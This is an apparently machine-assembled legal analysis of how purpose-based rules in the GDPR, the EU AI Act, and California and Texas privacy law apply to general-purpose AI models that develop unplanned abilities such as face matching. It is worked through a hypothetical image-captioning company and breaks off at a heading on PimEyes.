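# Purpose-based data rules and the unintended abilities of general-purpose AI models

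## What purpose-based data rules require, and what general training produces

Purpose limitation is the data protection principle that an organisation should collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name and address or a photograph of a recognisable face. Purpose limitation is one of many rules that apply, or apply more strictly, depending on the stated purpose of data or a machine. Much of European data protection law and much of the EU's newer law on artificial intelligence work this way.

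Purpose-based rules fit general-purpose models badly, because developers train these models on broad data and they can then perform many different tasks. Some can match faces, recognise the place in a photograph or link a record stripped of names back to the person it describes, although nobody built them to do so. For example, a company might gather captioned photographs from the web and train a model to describe pictures for blind users. After release, someone might notice that the model can also tell whether two photographs show the same person. Whether the company acquires new legal duties at that moment, had them all along, or has none because it never meant to match faces depends on what should trigger those duties.

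### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The idea has constitutional rank in the EU. Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, quoted in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), requires fair processing "for specified purposes". The working rule is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). An organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

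The duty falls on the "controller", the GDPR's word for whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. Under Recital 39, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, the controller should have settled its specific purposes by the time it collects the data, so a purpose it adds later counts as a new one.

Controllers may reuse personal data for some new purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, describe a two-step test in which the controller asks whether the new purpose differs from the old one and, if it does, whether the two are compatible. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including any link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned and safeguards such as encryption. Consent to the new purpose makes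 the test unnecessary, and the GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible by default, subject to safeguards. In an example from *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a book chapter on how the regulation applies to AI systems, a shop fails the test by collecting postal addresses to deliver parcels and then using them for marketing.

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), depends on the same statement of purpose, because it limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. A courier needs an address but not a date of birth. The captioning company can apply a similar test to its training data. To produce a description such as "two women laughing at a bus stop", a model needs training pictures with people in them, but it does not obviously need the people's names, and the company could strip names from the captions before training. If the company instead gives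 its purpose as "training a general-purpose model", the test excludes almost nothing, because almost any photograph and any name might improve some future task.

Lawyers were arguing about purpose limitation well before the current models. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, cite critics who held that innovation needs data without a predetermined purpose, and others who expected Europe to abandon purpose limitation altogether. Biega and Finck themselves argue that systems could use much less data than they do, citing studies of personalised search, recommendation, translation and image recognition in which additional data brought diminishing returns. That evidence is more useful for a system with a known task, whose developer can stop collecting data when accuracy levels off, than for one whose tasks are open-ended. *AI Meets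 the GDPR* urges developers to fix their objectives before they collect data, but concedes that this is not always realistic for systems "designed outside any concrete application area". Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is a specific enough purpose, since a purpose should let people foresee what will happen to their data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report by the German trade publication KIberblick, a new article would let developers process personal data to build and run AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without consent. The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member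 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had warned in February that the Commission's version risked weakening purpose limitation. A legal ground and a purpose are separate requirements, and a company with a legitimate interest must still say what it wants the data for. But EDRi's worry is reasonable, because once the law names AI development as a ground, "AI development" will look more like a sufficient purpose. The amendments are not yet law, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position only in February 2027.

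### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models rather than the handling of data, which the GDPR covers. One of the Act's main terms is "intended purpose". Point 12 of *Article 3*, as amended in 2026 and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, and it specifies the intended use in the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation.

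An inspector can therefore establish the intended purpose by reading the company's materials, without running the model. Advertising counts as well as the manual, so a company that forbids face matching in its instructions but advertises it to customers has a weak defence. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the captioning model's ability to match faces is not part of its performance. Purpose also helps define the Act's biometric categories. A system counts as remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people without their active involvement, usually from a distance.

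The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recall in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. The finished Act defines general-purpose models separately, by their ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their providers market them.

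### Two triggers inside the GDPR

The GDPR has the same mixture within its rules on biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of especially sensitive data, including biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies.

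Whether data are biometric depends on what they make possible, but whether the prohibition applies also depends on the purpose of using them. An optician might measure customers' faces by computer to fit spectacle frames. If the measurements are precise enough to single out a customer, they are biometric data, but Article 9(1) does not apply because the optician uses them to choose frames. If the optician starts using the same file to recognise shoplifters at the door, the prohibition applies from then on, even though the data are the same.

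The ICO's *Key data protection concepts* classes information extracted by technology as biometric data if it can uniquely identify someone, and as special category biometric data only if an organisation uses it to do so. An ordinary photograph meets neither test. Recital 51 of the GDPR treats photographs as biometric data only when they are processed by specific technical means of identification or authentication. According to *ICO publishes biometric data guidance*, a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, this happens when an algorithm extracts facial features and transforms them into a biometric record. Article 3(34) of the AI Act leaves out the GDPR's wording about identification, so the two laws define biometric data differently.

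### How general training works

A general-purpose language model begins as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The software takes a passage of text and withholds the next word, or fragment of a word.
2. The model assigns a probability to every candidate.
3. The software compares this with the word that really came next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so a confident wrong guess costs a great deal.
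4. The software nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

The right answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions this method as "self-supervision at scale".

Training on captioned pictures works on the same principle. In one common design, one part of the model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and another part turns each caption into a list of the same length. Among a thousand captioned photographs, each has one right caption and 999 wrong ones. Training moves the numbers for a photograph closer to those for its own caption and further from those for the others. In another design, the model writes the caption word by word, with the photograph as context, and training uses the error described above.

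Neither procedure specifies which features of a picture to use, and training tends to keep whatever reduces the error. Web captions often name people, and if forty captions in a batch mention a film premiere, the most reliable way to match each one to its photograph may be by the face. Training then favours parameters that register what distinguishes one face from another. As a by-product, two photographs of the same person can end up with similar lists of numbers, and comparing the lists gives a rough method of face verification, which means deciding whether two images show the same person. Similarly, captions that name towns favour parameters that register road signs and roof tiles. This reasoning makes such abilities plausible, but only measurement can show how often they appear and how strong they are.

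### Three meanings of "unintended"

Calling an ability like this unintended can mean that nobody wanted it, that nobody trained for it, or that nobody declared it. It is hard to establish what a large company wanted, because the people in it may have wanted different things. An outsider with access can check whether the company trained for the ability by examining its choice of data and objective. Any declaration would be in the company's documents.

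An ability can be unintended in one of these senses but not in another. A company might hope that its captioning model will match faces, because police forces would pay for that, but neither train for it nor mention it in the manual. Another might train its model to match faces, using labelled examples, so that it stops confusing relatives in family albums, without wanting it to identify strangers. A developer that discovers the ability and dislikes it may list it in the technical documentation as a known risk, which discloses it without making it a purpose. Clearview AI's face matching was intended in every sense, because the company scraped images from the web to train facial recognition and sold the resulting search engine. *AI Meets the GDPR* recounts that regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the UK fined it for processing the images without a valid legal ground.

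An unintended capability, in the usual technical sense, is something a model can do that its developer neither set as a goal nor specifically trained for. The AI Act's "intended purpose" depends on what the developer declares. A developer can therefore declare its intended purpose truthfully and still sell a model with an ability it privately hoped for.

### Which rule applies to the captioning model, when and to whom

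When the company collects the photographs, it is the controller. Pictures of recognisable people are personal data, though not yet biometric data, so the company needs a purpose and a legal ground for collecting them. It may also have to show that its purpose is compatible with the one for which the pictures first went online, but *AI Meets the GDPR* says it is unclear whether scraping counts as further processing or as a fresh collection.

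During training, the model converts everything in the pictures, including faces, into numbers. If someone could identify a person from those numbers, the company may hold biometric data under Article 4(14) without knowing it. A lawyer could object that a general captioning procedure is not "specific technical processing" of faces, and the definition does not settle whether it is. The answer matters little at this stage, because the company's purpose is not to identify anyone and so Article 9(1) does not apply.

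At release, the company becomes a provider under the AI Act, with an intended purpose of describing pictures for blind users. Discovering the face matching a month later doesn't change the documents that fix that purpose or the aim that Article 9(1) of the GDPR requires.

Then a shop uses the model to compare visitors with photographs of people it has banned. The shop has decided why and how to process those faces, so it is a controller, and because its purpose is identification, Article 9(1) applies to it in full. Under the AI Act it is the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company might be only a processor, handling pictures on the shop's behalf. If the shop has downloaded the model, the company may have no part in the processing. A private individual who uses the same model on a stranger's photograph may fall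 outside both laws, since the GDPR exempts purely personal activity and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Recital 18 of the GDPR adds that the regulation still binds controllers and processors who provide the means for such personal processing. That could cover the company, but it sets no clear duty concerning faces.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

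There are four main views on when the biometric duties should begin. On the stated-intent view, the company owes them only if it says or shows that it intends to identify people. A foreseeability rule would hold the company to what a careful developer could have expected training on captioned photographs to produce, whatever the manual says. A capability rule would apply as soon as the model can match faces, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A later-use rule would test each new purpose as the trained model passes to new users, starting with the shop's.

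Four factual questions bear on the choice:

- Does face recognition arise in models that nobody trained for it? If it does so regularly, a declared purpose is a poor guide to what a model can do, and developers can hardly call the ability a surprise.
- Can developers find such abilities before release? Duties based on foreseeable or actual capability presuppose tests that work.
- Does anonymous data stay anonymous? The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, but Recital 26 judges identifiability by the means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of available technology. A better model can bring old data back within the law.
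- Can developers withhold an ability that a model has? If a trained refusal or a filter holds, the law can reasonably judge a system by what it will do for its users. If users can get round the restriction, the underlying ability matters more.

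## The view that a developer's stated intent should trigger the rules

California and Texas adopted versions of the stated-intent view, which makes a company's duties depend on its own aims, in rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. California's privacy regulator first proposed a rule based on what a trained system could do, then replaced it with one based on intent. The regulator's files contain much of the argument over the change. Texas exempted AI training from its biometric law, with a condition about how people use the finished system.

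### California's change from capability to intent

The California Consumer Privacy Act directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to require risk assessments from businesses whose processing of personal information presents a significant risk to privacy. Before the processing begins, a business must identify what it plans to do with the data, the benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. The agency included some kinds of AI training among the activities that carry a significant risk.

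The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* dates the start of the agency's formal rulemaking to 22 November 2024. The agency published a revised text on 9 May 2025 and adopted it on 24 July. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved it on 22 September.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), a submission by a privacy advocacy group in Washington, quotes the November text. A business would have needed an assessment if it processed personal information to train automated decision-making technology or artificial intelligence "capable of being used for" any of these ends:

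- a significant decision about a consumer, such as a decision on a job or a loan;
- establishing an individual's identity;
- physical or biological identification or profiling;
- generating a deepfake;
- operating generative models, such as large language models.

According to the law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, the final rule, section 7150(b)(6), covers personal information "which the business intends to use" to train any of three kinds of technology: automated decision-making technology for significant decisions; "a facial-recognition, emotion-recognition, or other technology" for verifying a consumer's identity; or technology that carries out physical or biological identification or profiling. The final text no longer includes deepfakes, generative models or the general term "artificial intelligence".

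California's rule defines "intends to use" to cover more than a business's plans for its own use. A business also meets the definition if it permits others to make that use, advertises or markets the use, or plans to do any of these. Critics quoted the definition in their comments on the revised text, which the California Privacy Protection Agency summarises and answers in *FSOR Appendix B*. Even after the cuts, the rule goes further than most. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* describes its triggers for training as unique among state privacy laws.

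### The case for intent

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that an intent standard was necessary to clarify when a business that trains on personal information must carry out an assessment. The agency said the standard would also simplify matters for businesses by reducing the number of assessments, while still covering some of the highest-risk uses. Commenters had asked for such a standard.

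The point about clarity is stronger than it looks, because a business must finish its assessment before it processes the data, when it can consult its own plans but has no trained model to test. Under the November wording, the captioning company would have had to predict whether training on captioned photographs would produce face matching, and a wrong prediction could have put it in breach. Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) likewise welcomes the certainty that the Texas law gives developers of biometric technology about their legal position.

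An intent test leaves some uncertainty too. One commenter complained to the California Privacy Protection Agency that nobody could tell what degree of planning amounts to intent, and the agency answered only that the word "plan" is reasonably clear. The word is clear enough when applied to a written product plan, but less clear when applied to a sales team's hopes.

A second argument is that a rule based on possible uses would cover nearly everything. Commenters who supported the revised text said the earlier draft would have required assessments for an extremely broad set of activities. A large language model sold to correct grammar can also rank job applicants if someone pastes in CVs, so under that draft its developer would have had to assess a use it never offered.

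The November draft, however, listed generative models by name, so it would have covered the grammar model even if the agency had changed only "capable" to "intends". The agency also shortened the list, and the complaint about breadth supports that change at least as well as the change of trigger. A rule limited to models capable of identifying people might still be very broad, depending on how many general models can do so.

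The breadth of a trigger also matters less when the duty is light. EPIC notes that the November draft prohibited processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits, so an assessment could have stopped a training run. The final regulations instead describe restricting or prohibiting such processing as the goal of an assessment. A business sends the agency a yearly count of its assessments, the categories of data involved and a certificate under penalty of perjury. It must provide a full report within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks. Extending these duties to more developers would have been a smaller burden than the requirements businesses first opposed.

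CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued in February that the draft exceeded the California Privacy Protection Agency's statutory authority. Business associations also asked the agency to withdraw the regulations altogether, in a joint letter now in its files. After the agency revised the draft, CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, thanked it for adopting many of CIPL's suggestions.

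Others wanted more room for research. One commenter feared that even the revised rule would cover fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower set of data) when the researchers intended a low-risk use. A group of commenters argued that burdens on adjusting algorithms would fall hardest on smaller Californian firms, and that training involves no decision about any particular consumer. The agency replied to the first commenter that intent already limited the rule, and it did not accept that any of the listed uses was low-risk. On that reading, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model to label birds has no obligations under section 7150(b)(6), even if the model could also sort faces.

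When told that training carries less risk than using a model for decisions, the California Privacy Protection Agency answered that training has risks of its own. A model can leak data that re-identify the people in its training set, and those people have little knowledge of the training or control over it. This answer is hard to reconcile with the intent test, because a model can leak its training data whether its developer wanted a face recogniser or a captioning tool. The best defence of the rule is therefore the agency's other argument, that it limits costs. The agency's statement of reasons repeatedly uses the phrase "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and that phrase describes a compromise about workload better than a theory of risk.

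### EPIC's objection

EPIC objected that the new wording deferred to the business's intent, even though some technology can be put to high-impact uses whatever its maker wanted. A business could "self-certify out" of the duty by claiming it had no such use in mind when it trained the model. EPIC also criticised the removal of generative models from the list, since companies train them on scraped material without the knowledge of the people in it. It blamed the successive cuts on pressure from industry lobbyists and Governor Gavin Newsom. In *Testimony of John Davisson, EPIC Director of Litigation*, given on the day of adoption, Davisson (2025) told the board that it had "hollowed out" the duty to assess risks.

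The agency replied that a business cannot exempt itself by certifying that it isn't covered, because any business whose activities meet a threshold must comply. That is legally correct, but EPIC's worry is mainly about detection. A company that decides it isn't covered files nothing, so the agency has no document to question. EPIC cites New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, as a precedent. Employers there in effect decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and officials struggle to find those who decided wrongly. The comparison is fair, although the New York test depends on how heavily an employer relies on a tool, not on intent. Any rule triggered by something internal to the company has this problem. A rule triggered by a model's capabilities has less of it, because an outsider with access to the model can test those capabilities.

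### The captioning model in California

Suppose the captioning company is large enough for the California act to apply, and enough of its photographs count as personal information, a category that excludes publicly available information.

1. **Before the first training run.** Under the November draft the company would have owed an assessment without any argument about faces, because a model that writes captions is a generative model. Under the final rule it plans to describe pictures, so the face-recognition trigger doesn't apply. The separate trigger for sensitive personal information may not apply either. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), biometric information is sensitive when a business processes it to identify a consumer uniquely, which is again a test of purpose.
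2. **The wording of the brochure.** Emotion recognition is on the final list. If the company advertises that its captions convey how people in a picture feel, it may owe an assessment for that reason, although nobody has mentioned identity. The final definition of profiling leaves out physical characteristics that cannot reasonably be linked with a particular consumer, so the answer may depend on whose pictures the model describes.
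3. **Discovery.** A month after release, the company finds that the model can match faces. Its intent when it trained the model remains what it was, and it owes nothing new for the finished run.
4. **The next version.** Now the company knows what the training will produce. If it forbids face matching in its terms and means it, it can still deny the intent. If it knows that customers match faces and its terms allow them to, it arguably plans to permit that use.
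5. **The shop.** A shop asks whether it may compare visitors with photographs of people it has banned. The company agrees and adds face matching to its website. From here on it is marketing the use, and a denial of intent for later training runs would be hard to believe.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on how one reads an ambiguity in the rule. Grammatically, the object of "intends to use" is personal information, which the business would use for training. Permitting others to use it would then mean passing photographs to another firm that trains a face recogniser. Letting a customer match faces with a finished model would not count. The agency's reply to critics fits this narrow reading, because it refers to permitting or marketing the use of "consumers' personal information". On a broader reading, found in a National Law Review commentary and shared by commenters who worried about general-use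 models, the duty covers a business that lets others use the technology or markets its use. On the narrow reading, the company's permission to the shop would be at most indirect evidence of what it intends to train next.

### Texas and the purpose of the finished system

Section 503.001 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code requires a business to inform people and obtain their consent before it captures their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. The identifiers are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, amended this section. LegiScan's *TX HB149* gives the bill's date of passage as 22 June 2025.

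The amendment exempts the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing, evaluating or offering AI systems, unless the system is "used or deployed for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". The exemption still depends on purpose, but on the purpose for which the system is used or deployed, regardless of what the developer intended while training it. HB 149 is therefore only partly an example of the stated-intent view.

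The Texas Legislature's SB 2490, *Relating to biometric identifiers used in the performance of artificial intelligence*, was a purer example from the same session. It would have exempted AI and any training, processing or storage connected with it, except work done "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". The exemption therefore depended on why someone carried out the training. Read literally, this leaves a large gap, because training a face recogniser only produces a tool that can identify people later. A company building a face search engine could have argued that its training was exempt and only its searches were not. HB 149 rules out this argument because its test is based on the system's use.

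Under either version, the captioning company faces little legal risk while it trains. The biometric law may not apply at all if the company's software never extracts a record of face geometry, and if the law does apply, the exemption covers the training. Without the exemption, the company might have struggled to show consent, because under HB 149 a picture's presence on the internet is not consent unless the person pictured made it public. The law firm Alston & Bird infers that businesses still need notice and consent for identifiers in pictures that other people posted. Discovering that the model can match faces does not change the company's position, since nobody has yet used the model to identify anyone.

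The shop wants to recognise particular people, which ends the training exemption. But HB 149 also exempts AI developed or deployed to prevent or detect illegal activity, so a shop that looks for known thieves may not need consent. A nightclub that uses the same model to greet its best customers by name doesn't qualify for that exemption, and it must inform its guests and obtain their consent before it captures their faces.

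The enacted text doesn't specify whose use counts, so it is unclear whether the captioning company also loses its exemption because of the nightclub's use. Under a broad reading, one customer's decision could turn training that was lawful when it took place into capture without consent. A party would lose the exemption under a narrow reading only if it identifies people itself. The narrow reading is more plausible because a company cannot obtain consent for photographs it processed a year earlier. Another part of HB 149 also supports the narrow reading by protecting defendants from liability when another person uses their system in a prohibited manner, although that protection covers only actions under that part.

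HB 149 also has a clause on reuse. If a biometric identifier captured to train an AI system is later used for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, whoever possesses it must follow the law's provisions on possession and destruction and faces its penalties. The Security Industry Association lists notice and consent among the duties that then apply, but the clause doesn't mention them, so they would apply only if the training exemption no longer covered the identifier.

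The reuse clause covers the identifier itself. If the captioning company kept face measurements from training and sold them to a data broker, the clause would plainly apply. If it deleted them and sold only the model, a lawyer invoking the clause would have to argue that the model's parameters are themselves a record of face geometry. A similar clause in SB 2490, for identifiers put to "another and separate commercial purpose", had the same limit.

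### Not looking

Suppose two companies train identical captioning models on identical photographs. Alder tests its model for face matching before release, finds the ability and writes a report. Birch doesn't run the test. Neither company set out to identify anyone, so California doesn't require an assessment from either for that training run. When they train the next version, Alder's report will show that it knew about the ability, and if Alder lets customers match faces, the report will help prove that it planned to. Birch can still truthfully deny both knowledge and intent, so a cautious lawyer might have told Alder not to run the test.

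EPIC made a related complaint. The agency had deleted a sentence from the November draft that would have required businesses to identify safeguards for keeping up with emergent risks, and EPIC wrote that businesses could now "stick their heads in the sand" once a system was in use. The agency answered that businesses must update an assessment after a material change in their processing, and may still choose to watch for new risks as a safeguard. That helps with companies that already owe an assessment, but Birch has none to update.

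The agency's main reply to doubts about intent is that conduct proves it. The agency says that permitting or marketing a use "demonstrates a clear intent". This is persuasive for marketing, because advertisements are public and dated. But the reply addresses companies that lie about their intent, and Birch isn't lying. It doesn't advertise the ability because it has never looked for it.

The permission wording could extend the rules further. If Birch's licence allows any lawful use, Birch arguably permits face matching whether it knows about the ability or not. Commenters asked the agency to delete the wording because it would bring in general-use models whose main uses are low-risk. The agency kept it and denied that it has this effect. On the agency's view, Birch would fall outside the rules. But if the commenters are right, a developer with a permissive licence is answerable for whatever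 its model can do, and California has brought back much of the capability rule that it set out to remove. It is hard to read "permits" in a way that covers Birch but not the developer of the grammar model.

Texas law reduces the legal risk of testing. In actions under the enforcement part of HB 149, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. After a complaint, the attorney general may also demand a description of a system's purpose, intended use and known limitations, and of the metrics its maker uses. Alder's lawyer would have less reason to object to the test in Texas. But Birch still has no duty to run one, and a company that has never tested its system will have few known limitations to report.

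California's regulations contain a stronger remedy, though for a different problem. They treat personal information as sensitive if the business actually knows that the consumer is under 16, and a business that wilfully disregards the consumer's age counts as knowing it. The definition of "intends to use" has no such provision. The agency could add one, so that a developer who wilfully disregards what its training will produce counts as intending the result. To enforce it against Birch, though, the agency would have to show what a developer would have expected to find if it had looked, so enforcement would depend on foresight.

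## The view that purpose should cover what a model can foreseeably do

On the foreseeability view, a company's purpose includes whatever a careful developer would expect the training to produce, unless the developer has effectively ruled it out. Birch, the company that never tested its captioning model for face matching, would therefore not benefit from its ignorance.

The main argument for the view is that developers can predict the results better than anyone else because they choose the data and the training method. If the law accepts whatever purpose they write down, they can describe it narrowly without penalty, and the people in the photographs never learn what else the model may do with their faces. A developer must also settle its purpose before there is a model to test, which is another reason to define that purpose by what the developer can foresee.

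European regulators have adopted versions of this view in guidance on training data, on high-risk AI systems and on face databases.

### CNIL's test for a general-purpose model

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats the creation of a training dataset as processing that needs its own purpose. If the developer already knows how people will use the system, the purpose is easy to state. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that collects photographs of trains and their passengers as training data for software that measures how crowded the trains are at stations.

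A general-purpose model has no settled use. CNIL considers the purpose of developing one to be specified and explicit only if the developer states both the type of system and its "technically feasible functionalities and capabilities". The developer must therefore list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee during development.

CNIL accepts a purpose statement that describes a large language model that can answer questions, write emails and computer code, and translate, summarise and classify text. It also accepts statements describing a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender, and a computer vision model that detects vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture and road signs. It rejects the development of "a generative AI model" because the phrase doesn't include any capabilities, and a model "to identify a person's age" because the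 phrase doesn't include the type of model. It also rejects "Development and improvement of an AI system", which includes neither.

Passing this test doesn't make the processing lawful. The developer of the voice model would still need a legal ground and, if it processes voices to identify people, an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

CNIL also recommends, as good practice, that the statement mention the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk in use, such as those the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the functions that the developer has excluded by design. Its examples of exclusions are all technical: a language model that handles only short texts, a vision model too slow to detect anything in real time, and a classifier whose fixed list of categories leaves out feelings. The developer can add these limits after testing, so the statement may become more precise during development.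 CNIL further advises developers to consider the risks of any deployment that is known or reasonably possible, even if another organisation would be the controller by then.

### Broad marketing under the draft high-risk guidelines

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation among the high-risk uses. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so a provider might hope to avoid the high-risk class by describing its system vaguely.

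The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make vagueness count against the provider. Under paragraph 11, the provider should describe the system's functionalities in a way that leaves no ambiguity about its intended use. Paragraph 12 covers systems that the provider presents as broadly applicable. If the provider's documents, including contracts and terms of service, do not consistently limit such a system or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

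Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. PLMJ (2026), a Portuguese law firm, treats foreseeability as a condition and concludes that general-purpose systems will be high-risk only in limited cases. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. DLA Piper's reading fits the wording better, because "in particular" makes foreseeability a strong indication without requiring it. A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses has also not excluded them.

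DLA Piper also puts forward a contrary view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which covers changes of purpose by later users. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this view. But the view is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". Article 25 also applies to someone who modifies the purpose of a system that was not previously high-risk, which implies that the provider has already set a purpose.

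Paragraph 12 may decide whether the duties fall on the captioning company or on a shop that uses its model to check visitors against photographs of banned customers. If the company advertises the model for every kind of picture and job, the shop has arguably not changed the model's purpose, and the company remains the provider of a high-risk system. If the company has clearly excluded identification, the shop has changed the purpose and can become the provider itself.

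PLMJ objects that the draft blurs the Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The two can be reconciled by treating a foreseeable use as part of the purpose unless the provider has clearly excluded it, in which case it is misuse. But the Act defines intended purpose by the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and a use they don't mention is not specified in the ordinary sense. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has final authority on interpreting the Act, could reject paragraph 12 for that reason.

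The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. The Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. By early December the Commission had published only the draft of 19 May, so it is not yet known whether the comments have changed paragraph 12. Providers have some time to wait, because a 2026 amendment moved the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, to 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

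### The ban on scraped face databases

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans marketing or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. It also bans putting such systems into service for that specific purpose. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions.

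The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that scraping is untargeted if it collects as much as possible without focusing on a particular person or group. The ban therefore doesn't cover collecting pictures of one named suspect. It also doesn't cover scraping voices or scraping with software that isn't AI.

The European Commission's guidelines partly adopt a capability test. A database is covered if it "can be used" for face recognition, even if that is not its only purpose. But the guidelines exclude harvesting faces to train models that generate pictures of fictitious people. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes a wider exclusion for databases that "are not used for the recognition of persons", including those used for training or testing "where the persons are not identified".

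These statements do not fit together easily. Anyone with a face recogniser could run it over a folder of ten million scraped faces, even if the owner gathered them only to train a portrait generator. The folder's possible use for recognition suggests that the ban applies, but the owner's actual use suggests that it doesn't. The definition of a database helps a little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a database is a collection specially organised so that a computer can search it quickly. A plain folder of portraits isn't organised by face, though it would be if someone measured the faces and indexed the measurements. The exclusion itself, however, depends on what people do with the collection, so the guidelines mix capability and use much as the GDPR does in its rules on biometric data.

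The captioning company's training set is harder to defend than the portrait folder. Web captions often name the people in the pictures, so those people arguably are identified and the exclusion may not apply. A user can already search the collection by name and retrieve faces. Face recognition instead starts from a face and looks for a match, but someone building a recognition database would want named portraits. If the company strips the names before storing the captions, it has a much better claim to the exclusion. It may escape the ban anyway if its web crawler is ordinary software.

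### Could a trained model be a database?

If the company deletes the photographs after training, only the model's parameters remain. A lawyer could argue that these are a face recognition database. The definition is broad enough to include temporary and decentralised collections. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports the closest example in the guidelines, a firm that scrapes faces from social media, turns their features into "mathematical representations" and indexes them to check new images for matches. A model's parameters are also numbers derived from scraped faces, and a model that can name a stranger in a photograph gives its user much the same answer as a database search.

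But training doesn't create a separate record for each person. The firm in the example can look up, count or delete the faces in its index, but nobody can do that with a model's parameters. The captioning model's ability to compare two photographs supports the argument even less, because the user supplies both pictures and the model needs no stored faces. The argument is strongest for a model that can name many people from their faces alone. Even then, a court would have to stretch the word "database" considerably, and it might hesitate to do so when the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

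A more likely problem is a file that the company keeps after training. Suppose it stores the list of numbers that its model computes for each training photograph, so that it can quickly find duplicates by comparing the lists. The file is organised for search, and someone could use it to find other pictures of the same face. The exclusion for training collections may protect the company while it uses the file only to remove duplicates, but deleting the file afterwards would be safer.

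### PimEyes

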